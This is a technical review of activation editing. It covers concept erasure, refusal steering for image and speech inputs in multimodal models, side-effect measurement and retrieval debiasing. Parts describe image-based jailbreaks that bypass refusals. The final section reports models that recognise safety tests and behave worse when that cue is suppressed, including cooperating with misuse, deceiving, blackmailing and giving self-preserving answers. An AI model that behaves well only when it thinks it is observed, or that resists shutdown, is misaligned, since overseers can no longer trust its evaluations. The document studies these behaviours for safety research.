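In these layers the random erasures averaged between −0.007 and 0.001. Removing an arbitrary component of that size therefore doesn't bring the pairs together. This doesn't show that the deleted directions contained only the intended concepts, so Billa also ran behavioural tasks, in which 8 of 11 specificity checks passed.

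The three failures were not all signs of damage. In one, BERT filled in "not" or "never" in template sentences with 96.3% accuracy before the edit, and erasing negation had no clear effect. Billa says the baseline was too high for a drop to show, but accuracy could have fallen well below 96.3%. The templates were probably so easy that BERT could fill them in without the erased direction. In another, erasing negation slightly improved average accuracy across the deep layers on a task that depends on negation, although accuracy at layer 6 fell from 59% to 45.7%. The third failure was on a check for general damage, which required edited activations to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the originals. Billa reports that entailment failed this check at three layers, but only one of the three values given, 0.941, is below the limit.

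#### Refusing when the image is not enough

Suresh and colleagues also edited activations. While a model replied, they added the difference between its mean activations on questions it had refused and on questions it had answered. This adds a factor instead of removing one, but the controls are the same. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of three models and seven prompt conditions.

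The real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than the controls did. Neither control, a random direction of equal length or a direction from shuffled labels, clearly increased refusals. The researchers shuffled the labels within each category of question, so the mix of categories alone does not explain the effect.

The random direction also lowered InternVL3-2B's refusals by 3.6 points when the model was instructed to refuse if evidence was lacking. Under that instruction, the model refused 8.3 points more often with the real direction than with no edit, and 11.9 points more often than with the random one. It is hard to know how much such effects vary, because only one random direction was tested per model, and in only two of the seven conditions. A developer should try at least 20 random directions and see where the real one falls among them.

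To look for damage, the researchers sent each model 704 requests to describe an image, and the edited models refused none. However, this test is too easy to reveal moderate over-refusal. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned until they refused up to 99.9% of the unanswerable questions also never refused to describe an image. Questions that look unanswerable but aren't would have been a better test.

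### How common are side effects?

Two large benchmarks from 2026 measure the side effects of steering. Subtracting an image shift from every image activation is steering with a negative coefficient, so the results apply fairly directly to that method and less directly to projection.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affects 67 behaviours in three open models. For every steered behaviour, they used 96 prompts, five steering strengths and four replies at each strength. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line relating rating to strength for each prompt and averaged the slopes. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

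Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points. The experiment could not detect effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some of the remaining pairs may have weaker side effects.

The cosine between two steering directions predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variation. The best of several variants explained 23%. One reason is that cosine is symmetric, but side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. A low cosine with the refusal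 direction was no evidence that refusal would be unaffected.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures of success, side effects and robustness. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. One of the most effective methods raised the expression of a target concept by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.11 to 0.12 across eleven measures, each scaled by its range. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a written instruction also caused more side effects.

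Weak steering sometimes improved other scores. When the researchers reversed the direction, the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss, so it had come from the direction itself and not from slightly disturbing the activations. Reversing the sign takes little extra work and can serve as a control for any subtraction.

Side effects were often worse on unfamiliar inputs. Steering the smaller model with a difference of means increased expression of the concept by 0.31 both in English and in four other languages. But relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of the damage in the other languages.

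### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model answers half of 900 questions correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5/900) = 0.0167

or 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 2.4 points, so only a loss of more than about 4.6 points would stand out. A one-point loss would be invisible.

Asking both versions of the model the same questions gives a much more precise comparison, because answers that don't change add no noise. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is c − b, with standard error

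√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If removing the factor changes 3% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point. The standard error is 0.74 points when the two versions' answers are paired by question, so the loss is less than two standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 3,900 paired questions, or about 39,000 per version without pairing.

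Suresh and colleagues used paired comparisons to check their models on 650 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. InternVL3-2B's score fell by 0.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.38 to +0.46. The interval would be this narrow if six answers became wrong and three became right. With unpaired runs at 50% accuracy, it would have extended more than five points either way.

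A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that the edit is harmless, so it is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable and require the whole interval to stay within that limit. InternVL3-2B passes with a limit of two points but not with a limit of one, because a loss of 1.38 points remains plausible.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In Suresh and colleagues' main test, 900 questions shared 176 images, and a model that misreads an image may get every question about it wrong. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 176 independent questions, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.8 points. The researchers therefore computed their intervals by resampling whole images. If a model samples its words at random, some answers will change even without an edit, so the developer should run the unedited model twice to count them.

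### Damage to small groups

An average can hide heavy damage to a small group of questions. Suppose that 45 of the 900 questions are in Welsh and that an edit lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 60%. If the model loses nine correct answers and gains none, overall accuracy falls by only one point. Among the Welsh questions, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the damage, provided the developer has identified the group.

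The groups most at risk are often those that go against a correlation in the data. If texts are harmful more often than images, these are harmful images and harmless texts. Kumar and colleagues measure the problem by comparing accuracy on such examples with that of a clean classifier:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy/clean accuracy|

If the clean classifier gets 90% of these examples right and the classifier under test gets 63%, the score is 0.3. The score uses the clean classifier as a baseline because some of these examples may simply be harder.

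When a developer tests many groups for damage, about one in 20 undamaged groups will appear damaged by chance at the usual significance level. The developer can repeat the test on new examples from the groups that appear damaged. Correcting for the number of tests reduces false alarms but makes real damage easier to miss.

### Concepts that nobody listed

Probes and benchmarks can detect damage only to the concepts and capabilities someone thought to test. When Avitan and colleagues removed facial attributes, the amount of damage they found depended heavily on which control concepts they measured.

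One remedy is to rate ordinary replies on a long, general list of behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did. A few broad measures may detect many side effects, because a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in them. This pattern ranged from terse replies to longer ones with more explanation and initiative. But roughly half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed it. The effects on safety also differed between model families.

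Another remedy is to forecast which behaviours to test. Ong and colleagues collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from each model and trained a linear probe r for every behaviour at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at that layer from the activation at the layer to be edited. For an edit along v, the forecast effect on a behaviour is

r·(Wv)

Among the largest forecast effects, the forecast sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts were worse at identifying which effects would be large. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, so they can be used to choose what to test but can't replace testing.

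A developer can also estimate how well the list works by holding out part of it. They might measure damage to ten concepts while tuning the edit, and to ten others only once the edit is final. If the edit damages the held-out concepts more than the others, it has probably also damaged concepts that are not on the list.

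## Worked case: image input and refusal in vision-language models

Several groups have tried to restore the refusals that vision-language models lose when a harmful request comes with an image, by editing activations while the model runs. Two of their methods remove nearly opposite things. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, keeps the image's effect on the activation except for the part along a safety direction estimated from text. MARS, which D'Incà and colleagues published in June 2026, subtracts the average activation for plain coloured pictures and checks whether the remainder points towards refusal. If it does, MARS pushes the activation further in that direction.

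Zou and colleagues find that images make requests look safer to the model, whereas D'Incà and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that images align activations with refusal.

### CMRM: removing the whole image shift

An earlier method, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), removes the image's effect in every direction. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, run each request with its image, with no image, and with a blank picture. The edited activation is

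x′ = x_image + α(x_text − x_blank)

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. One formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would apply the image's effect twice, but the reported results fit the version given here.

The main test of CMRM used VLSafe, a set of requests with harmful wording and incidental pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of these requests without an image, 56.9% with a blank picture and 61.5% with the original picture. CMRM lowered the rate with the original picture to 3.2%. A version that needs less computation, because it uses one direction for the whole dataset, lowered it to 5.4%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points.

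The blank-picture result is good evidence that modality alone can weaken refusals, because a blank picture adds no content. It is also the easiest case to correct. If the attached picture is blank and α is 1, x_image equals x_blank and the formula returns x_text, which represents the harm because the harm was in the words. When the harm is only in the picture, x_text contains none of it, so the edited activation can represent the harm only as well as the model detected it in the image.

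### ShiftDC: removing only the safety component

Zou and colleagues designed ShiftDC for requests with the harm in the image. The model first writes a caption, with the request in view so that the caption covers the relevant details. Running the request again with the caption in place of the image gives x_caption. The unit vector s points from the average harmful text request to the average harmless one, and the edit is

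x′ = x_image − [(x_image − x_caption)·s] s

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep pair innocuous wording with an image that contains the harmful content. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. MM-Vet measures general ability on questions about images.

| Test | No defence | Image replaced by its caption | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
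| Attack success, generated pictures | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Attack success, words written in the image | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| Attack success, pictures with words | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |
| Attack success, FigStep | 62.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| MM-Vet score (higher is better) | 30.5 | 25.4 | 30.4 |

Most of the safety gain comes from the caption. When the image contains written words, replacing it with a caption lowers attack success by 26 points, and ShiftDC lowers it by only three more. With ShiftDC, though, the model can still use the image, so its MM-Vet score hardly changes, while captions alone lower it by five points.

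The three MM-SafetyBench averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests. They cover 13 topics, and on five, such as legal and financial advice, the model answers nearly everything even in plain text. On the other eight, attack success with written words fell from 52.7% to 9.6%.

Taking the dot product of the formula with s shows what the edit does:

x′·s = x_image·s − (x_image − x_caption)·s = x_caption·s

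The edit replaces the image request's safety coordinate with that of the captioned version and leaves everything perpendicular to s unchanged. A frozen probe with weights along s therefore gives the edited image request exactly the same score as the captioned version. Zou and colleagues show that harmful and harmless image requests become separable after the edit, but this follows largely from the formula. It is more informative that the models also became better at answering when asked directly whether a request was harmful.

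#### More than an offset

The caption supplies a signal that the image activations largely lack. Even probes retrained on image inputs reached only about 65%, compared with about 90% on text, so an image does more than add a constant vector. The probes did poorly even though the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which meant they could have used any difference between the datasets to separate the two. The test had only 64 distinct requests, so the 65% is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

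The shift also varies between requests. Its cosine similarity with the safety direction was above 0.7 for the harmful image requests that the models answered, and below 0.2 for those they refused. ShiftDC can correct for this variation because it computes a separate correction for every request, which requires writing a caption and running the model again.

Much of the failure in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, seems to have little to do with a shift. Xiao and colleagues read 200 of its unsafe replies. In 37%, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but missed the implication, for example by identifying a firearm and then explaining how to swap its parts. A constant correction cannot add information about a danger that the model has not detected.

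#### Harm that the caption leaves out

ShiftDC discards the image's own safety coordinate, so it also discards any sign of harm that the model detected in the image but left out of the caption. Suppose harmless texts average 3 on a harm scale, harmful texts average 7, and a request with a photograph of a home-made bomb scores 4. If the caption mentions a bomb, ShiftDC moves the request to about 7. If the caption lists only pipes, wire and a clock, ShiftDC may move the request to 3, which removes the weak sign of harm the model had detected.

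Xiao and colleagues tested ShiftDC on four newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies before and after the edit, and the score on MME, a test of perception and reasoning with images.

| Model | FigStep | Harm only in the combination of text and image | Harm in the text, harmless image | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6 → 22.8 | 56.7 → 86.5 | 33.3 → 42.2 | 2390 → 2332 |
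| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8 → 19.6 | 82.2 → 80.5 | 52.2 → 55.3 | 2111 → 1479 |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0 → 20.6 | 79.5 → 81.5 | 52.7 → 61.7 | 2177 → 2172 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8 → 54.2 | 91.1 → 92.2 | 79.6 → 80.3 | 2082 → 1902 |

Across eight safety tests and four models, unsafe replies became less common in 13 cases and more common in 18. ShiftDC did best on FigStep, where a caption can copy the harmful words. The large increase for Qwen3-VL came on requests whose text and picture are each harmless alone but dangerous together. A caption can easily fail to convey that danger.

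Every model also gave more unsafe replies to harmful text paired with a harmless image. A long description of a harmless scene may make the captioned request look more innocent than the original, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

ShiftDC lowered Gemma 3's MME score by 632 points, whereas Zou and colleagues found that it changed scores very little on older models. Different settings could explain part of the gap, since ShiftDC is sensitive to the choice of layers and Xiao and colleagues were using it as a baseline for their own method.

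That method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), leaves the image shift in place. It adds a trained vector that raises refusal on risky image requests while changing the output on harmless ones as little as possible. On SIUO, a set of requests in which the danger comes from combining the image and the text, it reduced Qwen3-VL's unsafe replies from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing more. Its MM-Vet score also held up, but the training data included all 217 MM-Vet questions as harmless examples. The MME score, practically unchanged at 2389, is better evidence that SRT preserves other abilities.

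### MARS: centering, then strengthening refusal

MARS needs no captions and no harmful images. D'Incà and colleagues compute a unit refusal direction d from text: the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the average for harmless prompts that it answered. They also average the activations for 128 randomly coloured pictures to get μ. For a new activation x, the method computes

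s = max(0, (x − μ)·d) d

x′ = x + (ρ/|s|) s

The step length ρ is the distance from x − μ to the nearer of two text averages, one for answered prompts and one for refused prompts. If s is zero, the activation does not change. MARS makes this edit at a single layer, selected using text data, and only while the model generates the first token of its reply.

Whenever s is not zero, s/|s| equals d. MARS therefore moves the activation by the full distance ρ if the score (x − μ)·d is above zero, however slightly, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average μ contains thousands of numbers, but it affects the score only through the single number μ·d, which is the threshold x·d must exceed for the activation to move. This may be why eight coloured pictures worked almost as well as 128.

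Centering affects only the measurement and the step length. Later layers receive x plus the push, which still contains the entire image shift. MARS therefore strengthens refusal selectively and removes nothing from the activation.

The table gives the percentage of images that five models refused to describe.

| Model | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, MARS without centering | Harmless, MARS | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, MARS without centering | Harmful, MARS |
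|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 99.2 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 | 63.9 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 14.8 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 97.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 51.1 |

Without centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless images, presumably because almost every image scored above zero and got the full push. Centering reduced this to 7.3%, and the model still refused 68.1% of harmful images.

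Raising the refusal threshold should reduce refusals on both harmless and harmful images, and it did in four of the five models. In Qwen3-VL, centering reduced refusals by 12.6 points on harmless images, but also by 19.4 points on harmful ones. Coloured pictures are a convenient zero point, but another threshold might suit a particular model better.

Gemma 3 is the exception, because centering made it refuse fewer harmless images and more harmful ones, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. The step length may be responsible. Without centering, Gemma's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a hard test with image questions, fell from 26.5% to 17.2%, so the step may have been long enough to garble some replies. These would not count as refusals, because D'Incà and colleagues count refusals by matching standard phrases.

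#### Does centering separate safety from modality?

D'Incà and colleagues argue that centering disentangles safety from modality. As evidence, they report that a separation score rose after centering in all three models they examined. The score is the average cosine between harmful images and d minus the average cosine between harmless images and d.

However, subtracting a constant cannot change the gap in dot products:

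(x_harmful − μ)·d − (x_harmless − μ)·d = x_harmful·d − x_harmless·d

A cosine also divides by the activation's length, and centering usually makes activations much shorter. Suppose that d is (1, 0), a harmless image is at (5, 12) and a harmful one is at (6, 12). Their cosines with d are 0.38 and 0.45, a gap of 0.06. Subtracting (5.5, 11) moves the images to (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), with cosines of −0.45 and 0.45, a gap of 0.89. The harmful image is one unit further along d than the harmless one before and after the subtraction, so a probe with weights d and a freely chosen threshold does equally well.

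Part of the reported gain in separation is therefore rescaling. In this example, the harmless image now scores below zero and the harmful one above zero. This is the useful change, because the switch in MARS depends on it.

#### Other safety tests

On HADES, a benchmark of harmful images, the five models refused between 17% and 65% of requests without steering and between 59% and 99.5% with MARS. The same text-derived direction also raised refusals on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful videos with innocuous wording, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. Both benchmarks consist of harmful material, so they do not measure over-refusal.

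The case for MARS on video would be stronger with results for harmless clips. A random direction with the same step length would also be a useful control, since ρ can be large and the published ablations do not include one.

#### The loss on Qwen3.5

Accuracy on the image questions in MMMU stayed within 0.1 points of the original in four of the models, probably because the switch stayed off for most questions. On Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. The model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU, though D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal.

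Centering did not cause the loss, because MMMU-Pro accuracy was almost as low without it, at 25.8%. The test with harmless images did not reveal the loss, since Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of them. Describing an ordinary picture is much easier than answering an exam question, and the two kinds of prompt may fall on different sides of the threshold.

It is also unclear whether the lost answers were refusals or mistakes. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that three vision-language models could decline to answer even though the image still affected their output. When told to decline unless the image clearly supported an answer, the models declined many questions they had answered before. Corrupting the image still changed the score of the first token in these replies.

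A model may therefore score lower on a benchmark without having lost its ability to perceive the image. But Gupta and Chakraborty's measurement shows only that the image had some influence, not that the model could still have answered correctly. For Qwen3.5, a developer could start by counting refusals among the questions the model used to answer correctly.

### Do images push activations towards "safe" or towards refusal?

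Zou et al. and D'Incà et al. could both be right about the same activations, because they measure from different reference points. Zou et al. compare an image request with a text version of the same request. D'Incà et al. take the cosine between an image activation and the refusal direction, which depends on where the activation lies relative to the origin, where every coordinate is zero.

On the harm scale used above, harmless texts average 3, harmful texts average 7, and the request with the photograph of a bomb scores 4. The image version is three units closer to "safe" than the average harmful text. Its score is on the refusal side of zero, but so is the harmless average. Zero has no special meaning for safety, so a positive score doesn't show that the image moved the request at all.

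The newer models' behaviour supports this reading. Without steering, they refused at most 0.5% of harmless images and between 0.2% and 22.9% of harmful ones. An image can align an activation with the refusal direction without making the model refuse. The models refused harmless images at high rates only when MARS treated any score above zero as a sign of harm.

The models themselves may also differ. Zou and colleagues studied two models from 2023. On one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yin and colleagues found that subtracting the average image direction restored many refusals. The prompts differed too, since one group studied harmful instructions and the other mainly asked for descriptions of pictures. The directions also differ slightly, because ShiftDC compares harmful requests with harmless ones, while MARS compares refused prompts with answered ones, and a model may represent harmfulness and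 refusal separately.

A direct test would measure harmless and harmful requests, each as text and as an image, along the same direction in the same layer of one model. If harmless requests scored higher as images than as text, images would be pushing them towards refusal. Until someone runs that test on newer models, developers should not assume that the shift they need to correct has the sign reported for LLaVA.

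### Speech

A spoken request can contain the same words as a written one, so modality is easier to isolate with speech than with images. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, estimated a refusal-related direction in Qwen2.5-Omni once from text and once from speech. The two directions largely agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.76. However, the speech clips were synthetic readings of the text prompts, and the model may internally convert them into something like a transcript. A photograph has no transcript, so the agreement may not carry over to images.

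Foo and Lee also found that the estimate depended on the choice of harmless prompts. Most of their harmless prompts came from templates, whereas the harmful prompts were ordinary commands, so the direction partly reflected the form of the prompt. ShiftDC and MARS have a similar weakness, because both take their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that directions computed from speech mostly made two audio models less safe, and concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering. Foo and Lee's result suggests that this conclusion is too general, at least for newer models.

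SARSteer takes its direction from text instead. It appends a written refusal, "I cannot assist with that", to harmful spoken requests and averages the resulting change in activations. Before adding this vector to new inputs, it projects out the ten main directions in which harmless requests vary, so that steering disturbs those requests less. In Qwen2-Audio, the success rate of harmful spoken requests fell from 51.6% to 10.8%. The average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the non-refusal rate on similar harmless ones rose from 70.2% to 80.0%.

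Lin and colleagues' tests of other defences show that a general benchmark can miss over-refusal. One defence, a written safety instruction added to the prompt, raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals only from 1.2% to 2.6% on AirBench, a general test of audio understanding, but from 21.6% to 63.6% on harmless requests worded much like harmful ones. Tests such as MMMU and MM-Vet could also miss over-refusal in vision-language models.

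A modality correction may have little left to do in more recent speech models when the harm is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of speech models and found that they refused harmful spoken requests about as often as written ones. Gemini-3-Pro refused more of them in clear speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

The models did much worse when only the sound revealed the risk. In one test, a speaker who sounded like a child asked for something suitable only for adults, such as how to use a power drill. Gemini-3-Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of its replies. When the prompt stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, so they often failed to act on information they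 had.

A correction modelled on ShiftDC could make this failure worse. If a developer used the transcript as the text version of the request, the edit would replace the safety coordinate of the child's request with that of an ordinary question about a drill. To prevent this, the text version would have to mention that a child is speaking.

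## Worked cases: language, document source and test cues

Removing a nuisance factor is easier when the readout only compares vectors with one another. Search engines often represent each document by an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. An edit can move all the embeddings without doing harm, as long as the right ones end up close together.

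### Language

In a multilingual archive, the distance between two documents' activations partly reflects their languages. Suppose a German summary of a court case is 3 units from its French translation, purely because of the language, and 2 units from a German summary of a different case. A search for similar documents will return the wrong case. Removing the language component reduces the distance to the translation to 0 and leaves the distance to the other case at 2.

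Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, removed language, the nuisance factor, from embeddings of summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German, French and Italian. The concept to protect was the content of the case. For each pair of languages, they fitted LEACE to the language labels of 3,808 summaries, 2,048 of which had their translation in the collection. They then measured how often a summary's nearest neighbour was its translation. The table gives the percentages before and after erasure for four of the ten embedding models.

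| Model | German and Italian | German and French | French and Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.3 → 2.3 | 0.8 → 3.0 | 4.0 → 26.0 |
| Multilingual E5-base | 12.4 → 74.9 | 17.8 → 74.8 | 82.1 → 97.9 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 17.5 → 82.6 | 30.0 → 85.2 | 83.1 → 98.3 |
| Nomic-v2 | 60.0 → 76.5 | 59.6 → 76.7 | 96.8 → 97.9 |

The E5 models had evidently encoded what each case was about, but the language component was large enough to obscure it. MiniLM stayed poor on German after erasure because its embeddings lacked the content, which erasure can't add. In E5's German and French embeddings, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the datasets of paired documents, the share of variance along that direction correlated with the percentage improvement at 0.79, so erasure tended to help most where one factor dominated the embeddings.

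Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser to the same documents they searched. That is reasonable for a fixed archive, but the gain might be smaller for documents added later.

Earlier results were less consistent. *Language Concept Erasure for Language-Invariant Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used LEACE as a baseline for multilingual search. Fan and colleagues describe the LEACE results as mixed and suggest that embedding models may already be close to their limit on standard benchmarks, or that erasure works less well when a short query has to match a long document. The second explanation can't hold for every method, because *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) reports consistent gains on mixed-language collections built from two question-answering datasets. Its method trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, finds the units whose activity depends on the language, and switches them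 off before reconstructing each embedding.

#### How separate are the languages?

A developer may want to remove one language's effect from a language model without disturbing the others. Marinov and colleagues estimated directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models by averaging the differences between the vectors for words and their translations. They found that the directions for two pairs with no shared language were mostly close to perpendicular under the causal inner product.

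Projecting out the difference between two languages also removes part of the difference between either of them and a third. Four languages from the same family, such as English, German, Dutch and Swedish, lie roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. In a regular tetrahedron, the English-German edge is perpendicular to the Dutch-Swedish edge but has a cosine of 0.5 with the English-Dutch edge. Projecting out the English-German edge therefore removes a quarter of the English-Dutch edge's squared length. The real tetrahedra are not regular, because similar languages lie closer together.

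The directions for two language pairs overlap somewhat even when the pairs have no language in common. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separates French text from Spanish. Directions involving German overlap with the one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. An edit that removes German might therefore affect capitalisation, and someone has to decide whether that counts as damage.

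Marinov and colleagues expect an English safety filter to transfer better to similar languages than to distant ones. They infer this from the geometry and did not test a filter or remove a language. When they added language directions to activations, the next word was more likely to be in the target language, but they gained little control over the text the models went on to write.

### Document source

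A political scientist who groups senators' tweets and bill summaries by similarity may get some groups full of tweets and others full of bills. Here the nuisance is the source and the protected concept is the topic. Fan and colleagues used newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that other researchers had sorted into 21 topics. They fitted LEACE to the source labels, divided the embeddings into 21 clusters, and measured purity, the share of documents on their cluster's most common topic. With all three sources together, LEACE raised purity for all ten models, for example from 33.0% to 48.3% for GIST-small and from 21.1% to 29.7% for E5-large.

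They also used summaries of the same US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the legal archive Oyez. Erasing information about the source raised E5-base's rate of finding the matching summary from 37.1% to 73.7% for Oyez and Wikipedia. The gain was smaller for sources that already had a similar style, such as LexisNexis and Oyez, where GIST-large improved from 78.7% to 83.4%.

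The paper's mathematical argument assumes that topic and source are uncorrelated, which is unlikely for bills and newspapers. If they are correlated, the eraser deletes some information about the topic along with the source. The purity scores already include the effect of any such loss, so the benefit was clearly larger than the damage. Balancing the topics before fitting the eraser might have increased the benefit further.

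#### Checks on unrelated tasks

Fan and colleagues tested for wider damage with two erasers, one fitted to bills and newspapers and the other to LexisNexis and Wikipedia. They applied each eraser to two embedding models and scored the results on 16 benchmarks: five in legal search, three in news search and eight in judging whether sentences have similar meanings. No score fell by more than 0.009 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a few rose slightly.

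With only two sources, LEACE deletes one direction out of several hundred. These benchmarks can detect damage from an edit that small, because deleting the direction of greatest variation, also a single direction, drastically lowered the legal-search scores. They are less informative about topics correlated with the source, because the tasks do not require a model to match documents across the two sources whose difference LEACE removed.

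Erasure did not help with pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets, perhaps because many outlets had only a few articles in the data. LEACE makes the average embedding of every outlet equal to the overall average. If an outlet has only one article, that article's embedding is the outlet's average, so LEACE replaces it with the overall average and deletes everything about its content. Fan and colleagues suggest merging small sources into broader groups, such as local and national newspapers.

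### Test cues

Developers test a model's safety by staging situations, such as an opportunity to blackmail someone, and observing its behaviour. If the model detects that the situation is staged, good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on a model's activations correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. Evaluators therefore try to remove the test cue from the activations. The protected concept is everything else that governs the model's behaviour, including its caution about harmful requests.

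Anthropic describes its method in the February 2026 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers recorded activations for contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt says the assistant is being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second says it is having a conversation. At every layer, they took the difference between the activations for the contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, scaled to about a tenth of a typical activation's length. Stronger edits began to produce garbled text.

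Of four such vectors, only the one from this pair clearly changed behaviour. It moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Rates of blackmail, sabotage of research, framing people for crimes and sycophancy stayed near zero, and accuracy on biology questions did not change significantly.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. All three vectors in that experiment moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10.

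The effect of suppressing the test cue varies between models. According to the two system cards compared in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, suppression sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect on safety differed between open models.

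#### Incomplete removal

If a model's behavior doesn't change after an edit, the cue may simply still be there. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test, using a second model that describes activations in words. After the edit, Opus 4.6 nearly stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but signs of the cue still appeared fairly often in its activations, though less often than before. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore does not show how the model would behave without the cue.

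A suppression experiment is also uninformative if there is little to suppress. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports suppressing and strengthening the test cue in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing it left the rate of self-preserving answers nearly unchanged, but only 0.8% of the model's answers had mentioned a test to begin with. Strengthening it raised that share to 5.2% and lowered the rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. This drop suggests that the cue can improve behaviour, but the comparison had no unrelated vector of the same strength as a control.

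#### Controls that are not neutral

Anthropic's control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In the audits of Opus 4.6, these controls had much smaller effects than the testing-versus-conversation vector.

On another model, such controls were far from neutral. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes a replication by the UK government's AI Security Institute on the open model GLM-5. One control vector, made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for test awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led the model to say that it was being tested and to refrain from blackmail. The team still thinks the cue probably had a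 real influence in Anthropic's experiments, but wants more evidence.

Controls with opposite effects can also cancel out when averaged. If one raises the blackmail rate by 20 points and another lowers it by 20, their average effect is zero, but an awareness vector that raises the rate by 15 points would not be unusual. The vector's effect should therefore be compared with the spread of effects across many controls.

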